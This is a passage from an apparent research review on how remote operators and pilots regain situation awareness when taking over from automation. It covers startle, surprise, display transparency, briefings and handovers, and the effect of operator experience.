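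Dekker also objects to the consequences for the people accused. In one criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator had been negligent for having "lost situation awareness". In an earlier article, *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel similarly argued that concepts such as complacency replace one label with another and cannot be proved wrong.

The main reply is that researchers can measure situation awareness and use it to predict performance. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) cites Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Of the studies that used objective measures, 89% found that awareness predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues had found much weaker links, but according to the article, they ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance.

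Endsley's result is a good answer to the charge that situation awareness is untestable. Experimenters can measure what people know separately from how well they perform, so they can test whether the two are related. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² ≈ 0.21), and an accident investigator has no test score from the moments before the crash. Dekker therefore seems right about the phrase as accident reports use it, even though the concept is useful in research.

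An investigator can avoid circular reasoning by identifying the specific mistaken belief and finding evidence for it other than the crash. In the Asiana case, the pilots said they had expected the autothrottle to hold their speed. That explains why they left the levers alone, and it gave investigators a reason to examine the manual and the training. Saying that the pilots had lost situation awareness would add nothing to this explanation. The evidence is weaker for Air France 447. The flying pilot may have feared going too fast, but much of the evidence for that fear comes from the same actions it is supposed to explain. His remark about speed provides some independent support, and the BEA presents the fear only as a possibility.

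## How startle and surprise slow the response

An alarm may startle a person taking over from automation, and the situation may surprise them. Startle is the involuntary reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a pistol shot, that makes the eyes blink, the muscles tighten and the heart speed up. Surprise is the recognition that events do not fit one's understanding, which must then be revised. The two can occur separately. Lightning can startle a pilot who was expecting a thunderstorm, and a display that quietly goes blank can surprise a pilot without making them flinch.

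Surprise seems to be more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle among US aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013. Only 37% of the startle reports involved an intense stimulus, such as a loud noise, so some of the others may have described surprise too.

### Changing the frame

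Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, explain both effects with a model based on "frames". A frame is a person's knowledge of how a kind of situation works, including what to expect and what to do. People use a frame to interpret what they see, and they feel surprise when what they see doesn't match it.

If a delivery robot reports that its path is blocked but the video shows an empty pavement, the operator can assume they misread the picture and look again. They can also keep the idea of an obstacle but refine it, perhaps to a sheet of glass, or drop it and consider that a sensor has failed. This last response, replacing the frame, takes the most effort, and people tend to avoid it.

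Stress makes reframing even harder because it draws attention towards whatever seems threatening and takes up the working memory that people need to compare explanations. They may end up confused, or switch to a new frame that is also wrong. Since startle causes stress, the model implies that a loud alarm could delay someone's understanding of a problem unrelated to the noise.

### What the reflex costs

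Thackray and Touchstone (1969), in *Recovery of Motor Performance Following Startle*, measured how long a loud noise disrupts a skilled movement. Thirty students used a small stick to keep a wandering dot at the centre of a screen. After two minutes, a 115-decibel burst of noise came through their headphones without warning. Their tracking error rose by 65% in the first five seconds and was still 16% above normal in the next five.

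The students also had to press a button whenever they heard a sound. They took 0.40 seconds to respond to the burst, compared with 0.46 for ordinary tones, so a measure like takeover time would not have shown the disruption. In an earlier experiment by Thackray, people took 0.89 seconds to respond to a loud noise and 0.37 to quiet ones. But the loud noise was the first sound they heard, so lack of practice may explain some of the difference.

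Thackray (1988), in *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, combined these results with those of other laboratories.

| After a startling event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The muscle reflex lasts | 0.3–1.5 s |
| People make a simple response, such as pressing a button, within | 1–3 s |
| Continuous hand control is worst for | 1–3 s |
| Continuous hand control may stay impaired for up to | 10 s |
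| Mental work, such as subtraction or matching symbols, may stay impaired for | 17–60 s |

Thinking takes longer to recover than movement. The upper limit of 60 seconds comes from an experiment that resembles an operator's call to a new task. In *Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983), thirty students watched a simulated radar screen for an hour until it failed. A noise was their signal to turn in their chairs and press keys to match numbers on another display. The noise was 104 decibels for half of them and 67 decibels for the rest.

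The average time to the first key press was almost the same, 2.91 seconds after the loud noise and 2.84 after the quiet one. But the loud noise left some students dazed while others started almost immediately, so their times varied more, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 second compared with 0.6. If the times in both groups were lognormally distributed, one person in a hundred would take longer than about 6.0 seconds after the loud noise and 4.6 after the quiet one, but fifteen people per group are too few to check those extremes. The startled students also made more errors in the first minute, an average of 3.1 compared with 1.9. After that, the groups no longer differed.

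Drivers seem to cope fairly well with the startle reflex. In a 1975 experiment that Thackray describes, Ziperman and Smith set off air bags without warning while people were driving. The drivers turned the wheel 72 degrees on average, but none left their lane.

Pilots did worse when they had a decision to make. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, startled 18 airline pilots in a simulator as they descended through cloud towards a runway. The startle came 40 feet above the height at which they had to abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway. The cloud extended 100 feet below that height, so all of them should have abandoned the landing. Five pilots performed normally and six reacted after a slight delay. The other seven either abandoned the approach immediately or reacted after a significant delay, and three of the 18 descended below 100 feet.

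Martin and colleagues count all seven pilots as performing very poorly. That seems harsh on those who abandoned the approach at once, since they would have had to abandon it a few seconds later anyway. The three who kept descending are better evidence that startle can interfere with a decision the pilot was already preparing to make.

### What it costs to understand the situation again

Surprise adds little time to a response that requires no thought. Thackray describes an experiment in which secretaries had to press a button beside their typewriters whenever a buzzer sounded, once or twice a week for months. In the first month they took about 0.8 seconds, a third longer than when they had been warned. By the end they took 0.6 seconds, 22% longer than with a warning.

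The delay can be longer when people have to work out what is happening. Landman and colleagues tested this with 20 airline pilots, who began by practising recovery from stalls. Each pilot then experienced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The experimenters told the pilot that the expected stall would happen as the aircraft passed a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, they said that the next part of the experiment was about sensory illusions, and just before the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttle levers.

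The pilots took an average of 2.02 seconds to make their first control input when they expected the stall and 4.12 seconds when they didn't. They also followed fewer of the recommended steps when the stall was unexpected.

| Recovery step | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
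| Lower the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The extra 2.1 seconds reflects more than the time needed to change frames, because the sickness scale had drawn the pilots' eyes away from the instruments. A late response could also explain some of the missed steps. The simulated aircraft dropped one wing if the pilot didn't stop the stall, and pilots who tried to level the wings at once failed the test of lowering the nose first. All the pilots recovered safely, and the time from their first input to the end of the descent was about 22 seconds in both conditions. Even so, a striking number of pilots missed steps they had practised in the same session.

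The experiment also couldn't completely separate surprise from startle. When pilots didn't expect the stall, their average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their startle rating rose too, from 1.2 to 4.3.

Landman and colleagues cite an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) in which airline pilots responded later to abnormal events when they were not expecting them, and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. Landman and colleagues point out that Casner, Geven and Williams did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

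### Why surprise probably matters more

The startle reflex is over in about a second, and its effects on thinking seem to fade within a minute. But a wrong explanation of what is happening can last indefinitely. The crew of Air France 447 still hadn't identified the stall when the aircraft hit the sea. A designer can therefore allow a second or two for startle, but no fixed allowance will cover the time a person needs to notice and replace a wrong explanation.

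The most recent experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight simulated flights, six of which included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning. Throughout each event, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The pilots responded 49 milliseconds later for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for startle and for differences between flights and pilots.

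These delays are small. Going from the lowest startle score to the highest would add about 0.2 seconds, less than the 0.26 seconds that the engine failure added by itself. The number task also measures pilots' spare attention rather than how long they took to understand the event. Chen and colleagues suggest that their surprising events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. For instance, pilots could land with the backup without working out why a display had gone blank. The experiment is good evidence that startle interferes with thinking, but it provides little evidence about how long people take to recover from a wrong explanation.

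### Unpredictable training and coping routines

Pilots who know what a simulator session will contain can choose the right mental frame in advance, so they get little practice at changing it. European and American regulators now recommend including startle and surprise in training for loss of control.

Landman, Groen and colleagues argue in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can make pilots respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation. Their group tested whether unpredictable practice would help. Twenty pilots practised handling an aircraft with uneven engine thrust. Ten knew each failure and the correct response in advance and practised similar failures together. The other ten practised without warning, in more varied conditions and in a mixed order.

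The two groups performed about equally well in control tests, but the pilots whose practice was unpredictable applied their skills better in a new situation. This benefit could have come from the variety, the mixed order or the lack of warning in their practice.

Airlines can't rehearse every surprise, so researchers have also tried general routines for regaining composure. The Dutch group taught twelve pilots a four-step checklist: relax deliberately, call out the basic flight readings, identify the problem and make a plan. Another twelve had the same training without the checklist. In four startling and surprising scenarios, the checklist seemed to hinder pilots' first responses, partly because they tended to start it too early. But pilots who had learned it planned further ahead and made more decisions before they had to.

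In *Training for Startle*, Jackman (2017) reports that Mike Gillen, an airline captain and researcher, told a safety conference that wrong decisions at the start of an emergency often delay the recovery. If the aircraft is already under control, a routine that takes a few seconds could save more time than it takes by preventing a wrong decision.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, supported a trial of another coping technique with forty KLM pilots, using a session short enough to fit into ordinary airline training. The results were promising for how the pilots collected information after an unexpected event, but they were all volunteers and may have been more willing than other pilots to use the technique.

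In a trial with an airline, pilots learned to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few did this when they later faced a surprising emergency in the simulator, and most had a low opinion of it. The trial shows that people may not use a routine even after an instructor has introduced it. The movement itself may still be useful, since these pilots had received less explanation and practice than those who learned the checklist.

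### Do remote operators get startled or surprised?

No published experiment seems to have tested startle or surprise in remote operators, so the effects on them have to be inferred from studies of pilots, drivers and students.

Startle is probably a minor problem for these operators, because they are in no physical danger and their employer can choose a quiet alert. In the radar experiment, the quiet noise produced the same average response time as the loud one, with less variation and fewer errors. Operators also know that calls will come. If they are like the secretaries with the buzzer, not knowing exactly when a call will come should add only a fraction of a second. They could still feel stress if the robot might hurt someone.

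Surprise is harder to rule out than startle, because an operator can expect a call without knowing what the problem will be. An operator who hasn't been watching the scene has no earlier picture of it that events could contradict, but can still arrive expecting the wrong problem. If the last nine robots stopped for parked bicycles, the operator may look for a bicycle when the tenth has a broken wheel.

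An incorrect alert could have the same effect. The experimenters gave Landman's pilots a wrong frame, and a robot that misreports a failed sensor as a blocked path would do much the same to its operator. Reporting a cause is still useful, since Scholtz's operators understood the situation far sooner when the vehicle gave one, but operators have reason to check the cause against the video before acting on it.

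A coping routine may suit remote operators better than pilots if the robot can wait. When a robot is standing safely on a pavement, its operator can spend ten seconds checking its position, its surroundings and the reported fault, and lose only that time. If the robot has to move at once, the operator must move it before starting the routine, and the checklist trial suggests that some people would start the routine too soon.

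## Displays and briefings that speed understanding

If the robot reports a broken wheel, an operator who expects another parked bicycle should find the problem sooner. A display can also show where people are standing, which way the cameras face and what the robot plans to do next. But the operator has to take in each item before it can help, and some displays that improved people's understanding also slowed those people down.

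### What the automation is doing, why, and what it expects

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the best-known model of transparency in 2014. It describes what a machine would have to display to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the machine displays its goal and what it is doing. At the second, it adds its reasons and constraints. At the third, it adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

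Suppose a delivery robot proposes to pass a rucksack on the left. The first level shows the operator only the planned path. The second adds the reason, that the gap on the right is too narrow, which the operator can check against the video. The third adds that the predicted distance from the kerb is 10 centimetres but the robot can't locate the kerb's edge precisely, which might persuade the operator to choose another path.

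Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans in order of preference. Its first choice was sometimes wrong because it lacked information that the operator had. People made better choices when the agent also displayed its reasons and predictions. They did not report a heavier workload or take longer, although earlier experiments had found that transparency slowed people down.

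A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload, especially when people were judging a machine's proposals. Its effect on response time was less consistent.

These results apply well to a remote assistant who approves a robot's plan. They are weaker evidence about operators who join without context, because the people in Mercado's experiment already knew the mission and the map. Chen's model also mainly covers the machine's plans and reasoning, but an operator who has just connected has to learn about the street as well.

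### Marking road users in the video

DLR has tested whether sensor data can make a street scene easier to understand. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people helped a simulated shuttle bus turn left at a city junction where it could not get a signal from the traffic lights. They watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians and pressed a button when they saw a safe gap. In half the trials, the display drew three-dimensional boxes around the road users relevant to the turn. Fog also limited visibility to 25 metres in half the trials.

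The boxes cut the average collision rate in fog from 0.41 to 0.11, about the same as in clear weather. Some individual scores were above 1, so the rate apparently counts collisions rather than failed turns. People also rated their own awareness much higher with the boxes, but they did so on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which tends to reflect confidence, so the collision rate is better evidence.

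The boxes also made people slower to approve the turn, which took an average of 28.3 seconds with boxes and 23.5 seconds without. Schrank and colleagues suggest that people were being more careful, or that the boxes competed with the video for their attention. Caution seems likely to account for much of the delay, because anyone who rejected a risky gap had to wait for more traffic to pass before the next one. The longer decision time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people took longer to understand the junction.

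*Improving road user perception in adverse weather* (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier DLR experiment with 34 people that used the same kind of left turn. Participants again had fewer collisions and better awareness with augmented video, especially in fog.

Sensor data can also help when the connection is poor, because it needs much less bandwidth than video. In *Assisting the Remote Assistant*, Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024) showed 117 people short clips of city traffic online, with and without an overlay of sensor data. The overlay's effect depended on video resolution, but only for questions about what people had perceived. An overlay may therefore help someone notice a cyclist in a blurred picture without helping them work out what the cyclist will do.

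In a simulator, the software has the position of every road user, but a real detector could miss a pedestrian in fog. An operator who had come to rely on the boxes might not search the rest of the picture.

### Choosing the cameras

Operators want to look around when they join a scene. Mutzenich cites field trials in which operators first panned the cameras after a vehicle ran into trouble, even though this added a fixed 18 seconds before they could drive on.

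Mutzenich tested whether a rear view would help remote operators, using the 94 people who watched driving videos online. Some clips had a rear-view picture in the top left corner, about 30% of the size of the main one, and some had sound from the road. People answered slightly fewer questions correctly with the rear view, and sound made no difference.

The result doesn't show that rear views are useless, because none of the questions required information from the rear. The extra picture could only distract people or leave their scores unchanged. The rear view also covered part of the forward view, although Mutzenich had checked that it hid nothing relevant. An operator who is about to reverse needs to see behind, and the experiment suggests that the display should bring up the rear view then instead of showing it all the time.

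DLR's left-turn experiment also compared the driver's view with two raised ones, one from above and behind the bus and one from directly overhead. The view made little difference overall, but it mattered in fog without boxes. Collisions then averaged 0.36 with the driver's view, 0.23 with one raised view and 0.65 with the other. With boxes, the rate was 0.12 for all three views. It is unclear which raised view did worse, because the paper's text and its table of camera positions label them in opposite ways. A camera 30 metres up would probably show very little when visibility is 25 metres.

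Operators also need to know which way a camera is pointing. Mutzenich and colleagues describe an operator who drove a robot into a crowd, believing its camera faced forward when it had turned 90 degrees to the left. They recommend combining video with a map, since video gives a better sense of the surroundings and a map gives a better sense of location. A headset may help people look around, as it made Mutzenich's viewers about a second faster, but it doesn't show which way the robot will move.

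### A display that doubled the takeover time

Graf's doctoral thesis *Far Out* (LMU Munich, 2024) describes a display for remote operators taking over an automated car. Eighteen people watched recordings of real streets and imagined that an obstacle or a road closure had stopped an automated car there. They pressed a button when they felt they understood the scene well enough to take control. Half the trials used the new display, which highlighted the obstacle, showed the predicted paths of other road users, and added a second screen with a map and a picture from the car's laser scanner.

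| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before taking over | 17.0 s | 35.1 s |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 31% | 51% |

People learned more with the display, but some of the improvement may have come from looking for longer. Those who took longer tended to score higher, by about half a percentage point per second. If the extra time caused the higher scores, the 18 additional seconds would account for about 9 points of the 20-point improvement.

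Graf uses the same relationship to estimate that an operator would need up to 50 seconds to answer 60% of the questions correctly. That estimate is too precise, because time explained only 19% of the variation in scores. It is more worrying that people pressed the button when they felt ready and, even with the display, could then answer only half the questions.

Afterwards, people praised the highlighted obstacle, the predicted paths and the laser picture. They found the map unhelpful for the task and too prominent. They also asked for a danger rating, a countdown, the car's state before the request, and markings for approaching pedestrians and the edges of the street.

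Graf then tried a much simpler display that put a warning sign next to whatever the car had misidentified. The car's software first labels every part of the camera image as road, vehicle, sky and so on. A second program generates a new image from the labels alone, and a third step compares it with the camera image. If the software has labeled traffic cones as something else, the generated image won't contain cones, and the mismatch shows where the error is.

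Fifteen people watched a simulated junction blocked by roadworks. After seven seconds, they answered 40% of questions correctly with a warning sign and 10% without it. After ten seconds, they answered 80% correctly with the sign and either 38% or 50% without it, as the thesis's table and text give different figures. Each average in the table is based on only four or five scores. Everyone watched for a fixed time, so the experiment can't show whether the sign would have made people take over sooner.

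The results are still consistent. People spent time reading the full display because it had a lot on it, while the warning sign showed them where to look. Nobody has compared the two displays on the same scene, but an operator in a hurry would probably do better with the sign.

### When an expected alert does not appear

Drivers respond sooner to a sound or vibration than to a light alone, but an operator watching several vehicles also has to decide whether to respond at all. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor fleets of three to nine simulated vehicles and call for a remote driver if a vehicle got stuck. Each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary and a short message giving the reason, such as congestion. The video's border turned from green to amber after ten seconds at a standstill, and to red if the vehicle could not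 determine whether it would be able to move again.

At the end of each trial, one vehicle stopped for much longer than ten seconds but its border didn't change. Bogg and Birrell expected people to miss more of the stops that needed help. Instead, people intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a general urge to act, which the amber border calms by suggesting that the vehicle is aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that people had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was moving. If the border stayed green while the timer kept counting, the two signals conflicted, which gave people reason to suspect a fault. The silent stops also always came last in the trial, which may have affected how people responded.

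The amber border also made people less likely to intervene when a vehicle needed help. An alert that means "stopped, but probably fine" can wrongly reassure an operator.

Operators were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still. More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting on or off, which took 45 seconds on average. The operators couldn't see inside the vehicle, and as time passed some began to doubt that the stop was deliberate. Several suggested a camera in the cabin or more messages. An update such as "one passenger still boarding" would give them a reason to keep waiting.

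### Explaining a failure, and explaining it wrongly

The vehicle's message about whether it needed help influenced people more than anything else on that screen. They intervened 92% of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't.

In a 2021 study, Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova showed non-experts a robot that failed while fetching objects in a home, and varied how much the explanation of the failure included. People were best at identifying the problem and a solution when the explanation gave the context of the failure and the robot's previous actions. A person can learn what to move from "Found the cup, moved to it, but could not pick it up because it is behind the bowl", whereas "Could not pick up the cup" only identifies the failed step. Explanations generated by a trained model worked about as well as ones the researchers had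 written by hand, even in an office the model had not been trained on.

Newer systems can produce these explanations from video. Jiafei Duan and colleagues presented one such model, AHA, in 2025. It was trained on simulated failures to describe what went wrong when a robot arm handled an object. In the main tests of such systems, researchers check whether the description is correct and whether it helps the robot correct itself. They don't time newly arrived operators with and without the description, so the results don't show how many seconds it saves.

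A model can also produce a fluent summary that is wrong. Bogg and Birrell's figures give a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 stops, 50 of which need help, and the vehicles ask for it in 45 of them. At the response rates in the experiment, operators would deal with about 41 of the 45. There is about a 73% chance that they would miss all five unreported stops. They would also intervene needlessly in about 57 of the 950 stops that need no help.

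The calculation probably overstates the danger a little, because an operator would eventually notice a vehicle that never moved. It also leaves out a worse case, in which the robot requests help but reports the wrong cause. If a summary lists a cable as the cause when the wheel motor has failed, the operator may search the picture for a cable that isn't there. Landman's pilots, who had been led to expect something other than a stall, took twice as long to respond to one.

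The summary should separate what the robot measured from what the model inferred. "Left wheel not turning" comes from a sensor, while "cable caught in wheel" is a guess that the operator can check if the display also shows the image it was based on. A confidence percentage would help only if it matched how often the model was right.

### Logs and handovers between people

People in other jobs often have to take over a situation that someone else has been following, and some of their methods for doing so have been tested.

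Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman worked on naval displays that show the movements of many aircraft. Their tool automatically detected significant changes and listed them in a table beside the map, so that someone returning from an interruption could read what had happened. They compared it with a fast replay of the missed period. People found the replay appealing, but the list helped them far more. With a replay, viewers still have to find the important changes themselves, and the live situation keeps changing while they watch.

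The people in those experiments had seen the situation before the interruption, so the list updated what they already knew. The log may be even more valuable to an operator who hasn't seen the situation before, but that operator also needs to know the current state before a list of changes makes sense.

Air traffic controllers use a fixed procedure when one relieves another. In the US, the incoming controller first studies the displays and listens to the radio. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing from a checklist and answers questions, and the two state explicitly when responsibility passes. The outgoing controller stays for a while to check that nothing was left out.

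Even with this procedure, reviews of controllers' errors have found that many happen soon after a change of controller. If controllers work for an hour at a time, a quarter of their errors would fall in the first fifteen minutes by chance alone, so only a larger share would suggest that the change itself is risky. The pattern is still a reason for the robot to keep its own obstacle detection running after the operator takes over.

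The strongest evidence that a structured briefing can prevent harm comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a routine for doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might happen and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors and preventable harm fell after children's hospitals introduced I-PASS, and that handovers took no longer.

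The hospitals also trained and observed their doctors and ran a campaign to promote the routine, so the study can't show how much the order of the items contributed. It compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements over the same period may have affected the results. A doctor also has minutes for each patient and can question a colleague, while an operator may have only seconds to take over from a robot.

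### A ten-second briefing for a stuck robot

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so ten seconds allows about 25 words. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped on a pavement with something caught in its wheel. It could play this message as the video appears:

> It is safe to wait. A person is approaching from behind. The front left wheel is jammed, possibly by a cable. Reversing once did not free it. The camera faces left. The system proposes reversing again.

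| Item | Reason to include it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to wait | I-PASS starts with severity; Graf's participants asked for a danger rating and a countdown | Moderate, from hospitals and interviews |
| Person approaching from behind | Marking road users reduced collisions in DLR's trials | Good for boxes on video, untested for speech |
| Front left wheel jammed | Scholtz's operators gained awareness far sooner when the vehicle reported a cause | Large difference, but the failures also differed |
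| Possibly by a cable | Operators tend to follow the machine's message, so a guess needs a label | Indirect |
| Reversed once, no change | People diagnosed failures better when they knew the robot's earlier actions | Good, from non-experts and a household robot |
| Camera faces left | An operator who misjudged this drove into a crowd | One incident |
| Proposes reversing again | Mercado's operators judged plans better when they could see more of the reasoning | Good for plans, weaker for cold arrivals |

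The robot proposes to reverse towards the approaching person. The operator can already find this mistake, but only by considering both items together. The display should bring up the rear camera at the same moment, since the operator now has a reason to look at it.

The briefing leaves out the delivery address, the battery level and the route, which the operator can look up if the decision depends on them. When experts rated information for Graf's display, eight out of ten gave obstacles the highest mark, and none gave it to the task's objectives.

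The operator can watch the video while listening to a spoken briefing. Reading a written version would take their eyes off the video, but they could reread it, so the display should keep the text on screen. As in I-PASS, the operator could then confirm the main point, for instance by tapping the jammed wheel on a diagram before the controls unlock. That would add a second or two and catch some misunderstandings.

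Nobody has tested this briefing. A fair trial would give operators the same failures with no briefing, with a correct briefing and with one that names the wrong cause. It would measure mistakes as well as the time to the first safe command. Ten seconds is too long if the robot is on a tram line. In that case the message should be only "Move now, clear behind", if the robot's sensors can confirm that the space behind it is clear.

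## What experience and training change

Experienced operators should need fewer of the facts that a briefing gives everyone. Someone who has freed fifty jammed wheels may recognise another from the way the robot pulls to one side. Psychologists have studied this kind of recognition mostly in chess players and firefighters, and only a few experiments have tested whether it speeds up a takeover.

### Recognising a situation instead of working it out

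In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real chess games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the board from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. The master lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had learned many common groups of pieces and remembered each group as one item. In later experiments, masters kept a small advantage on random boards, possibly because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

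Traffic also has patterns, such as a car closing fast on a lorry in the slow lane, which will probably pull out. A driver who knows this pattern sees where the vehicles are, understands what that means and predicts the next move all at once, while a new driver has to notice the two speeds and work out the rest. The hazards in Lu and colleagues' motorway clips didn't help viewers reconstruct the traffic scene, but the experiment didn't compare experienced drivers with new ones.

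In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. The commanders said they seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, and that brought to mind what to aim for, what to watch, what should happen next and what usually works. They imagined carrying out the usual action, and if they foresaw a problem, they changed the action or considered the next one that came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

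An operator who recognises a wheel spinning on wet leaves could likewise back the robot up straight away, expecting it to move. If it doesn't, the problem is probably something else. Klein's evidence came from people's memories of their own decisions, which may be more orderly than the decisions were, and it doesn't show how many seconds recognition saves.

### Knowing where to look

Experience can also save time by teaching people where to look. In a common model of supervision, people look at something because it is conspicuous, they expect something to happen there, it matters, or looking takes little effort. Experience can teach a driver to expect a pedestrian beside a parked van, even though it can't make the pedestrian more conspicuous.

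In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where untrained people look when they watch robots. Twelve people watched eight minutes of video of two household robots, each with three camera views, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each kind of activity, the researchers compared its share of gaze shifts between the robots with its share of the viewing time. Precise arm and gripper movements attracted more shifts than their duration would predict, while driving or idle robots attracted fewer.

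That habit is worrying in a supervisor because a robot that has stopped moving may be the one that needs help. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. However, Zhou and colleagues did not ask people to look for failures, and they had people talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. They also did not test experienced operators, so it is unknown whether practice corrects the habit.

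People who watched the same kind of scene were drawn to similar actions. Their agreement was between 0.54 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), compared with 0.24 for all twelve people together. The scene therefore seems to influence untrained people's gaze considerably, although each person saw a different pair of recordings.

### Experienced drivers

The best evidence that experience helps people regain awareness faster comes from driving. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*, note that the drivers who needed eight seconds in Samuel's experiment were aged 18 to 22. Wright and colleagues then tested middle-aged drivers, who either got an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard or drove manually throughout. The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall than the young drivers and needed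 less warning to become as aware as someone driving manually.

If the middle-aged drivers needed less than eight seconds of warning, they presumably managed with six or four, the only shorter warnings in the experiment. The difference between the age groups could still be small, because the young drivers may have needed only slightly more than six seconds. Middle-aged drivers also differ from 20-year-olds in more than experience. For instance, they may trust the car less and get less absorbed in another task.

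A later experiment offers limited evidence that six seconds' warning is enough for young drivers. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) gave 21 people with an average age of 20.6 a six-second alert after they had played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or done nothing. The activity made no significant difference to how well they anticipated hazards, and the researchers concluded that six seconds was enough. But the car was also driving itself when people had no other task, so the experiment could not detect whether people in all four conditions anticipated hazards less well than they would have when driving manually.

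Familiarity with automation helps people respond sooner. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people and found that slow responses were less likely among those with earlier experience of changing control or familiarity with automated vehicles. Familiarity also made takeovers feel less demanding when drivers chose to take over, but it made no significant difference when the car required them to. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* also reports that takeover times get shorter as people gain experience with automated driving. These results on speed don't show that familiar drivers understand the situation better when they act.

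Some differences between drivers have little to do with experience. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the most important predictor of whether people avoided a collision during a takeover, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

### When to help a robot in a tunnel

Experienced robot operators may do better by waiting before they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Yanran Jiang and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could see a growing 3D map, the robot's planned path, its camera images and its status, and could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

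The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. Each tunnel included some delays and one planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. The run stopped as soon as the person placed a waypoint, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

After the experiment, the researchers grouped participants by self-reported experience. Eleven were novices, eleven were intermediates who knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator, and the remaining five were experienced with the simulator or with AI and robotics.

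Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, often when the robot paused near a wall or returned to areas it had already covered. Intermediate and experienced participants waited until closer to the planned failure. One intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

Responding early usually helps in a takeover experiment because a hazard is getting closer. In this experiment, the robot could recover from some delays on its own, and anyone who intervened during one of those had used their only intervention before the real failure. The robot did not explore significantly more ground after novices intervened than it did without help. In the third tunnel, it did better alone than with people's help. Its one serious mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel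 it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few people noticed and corrected it.

The robot explored more after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than after help from novices, but waiting before helping may not be the reason. Experienced people also used waypoints that directed the robot away from trouble, while the others often chose poor ones. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the narrow passage where it would get stuck. Allowing only one intervention per run also makes helping early look worse than it is, because a real operator could help again.

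The statistics make the group differences look more certain than they are. The 27 people produced 108 runs, and Jiang and colleagues report 96 error degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus the 12 combinations of tunnel and experience. This suggests that they treated every run as independent. But a patient person will probably wait in all four tunnels, so that person's four times provide less information than times from four different people. A comparison between groups should have 24 error degrees of freedom, which is 27 people minus 3 groups.

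The finding that experience affected where people placed waypoints is especially fragile. With 24 degrees of freedom, even an unchanged test statistic would be right at the usual threshold for significance. The comparison with the unaided robot also appears to rest on a single run in each tunnel, and only five participants were experienced. These limits make the study more useful for suggesting how experts behave than for measuring how much better they are.

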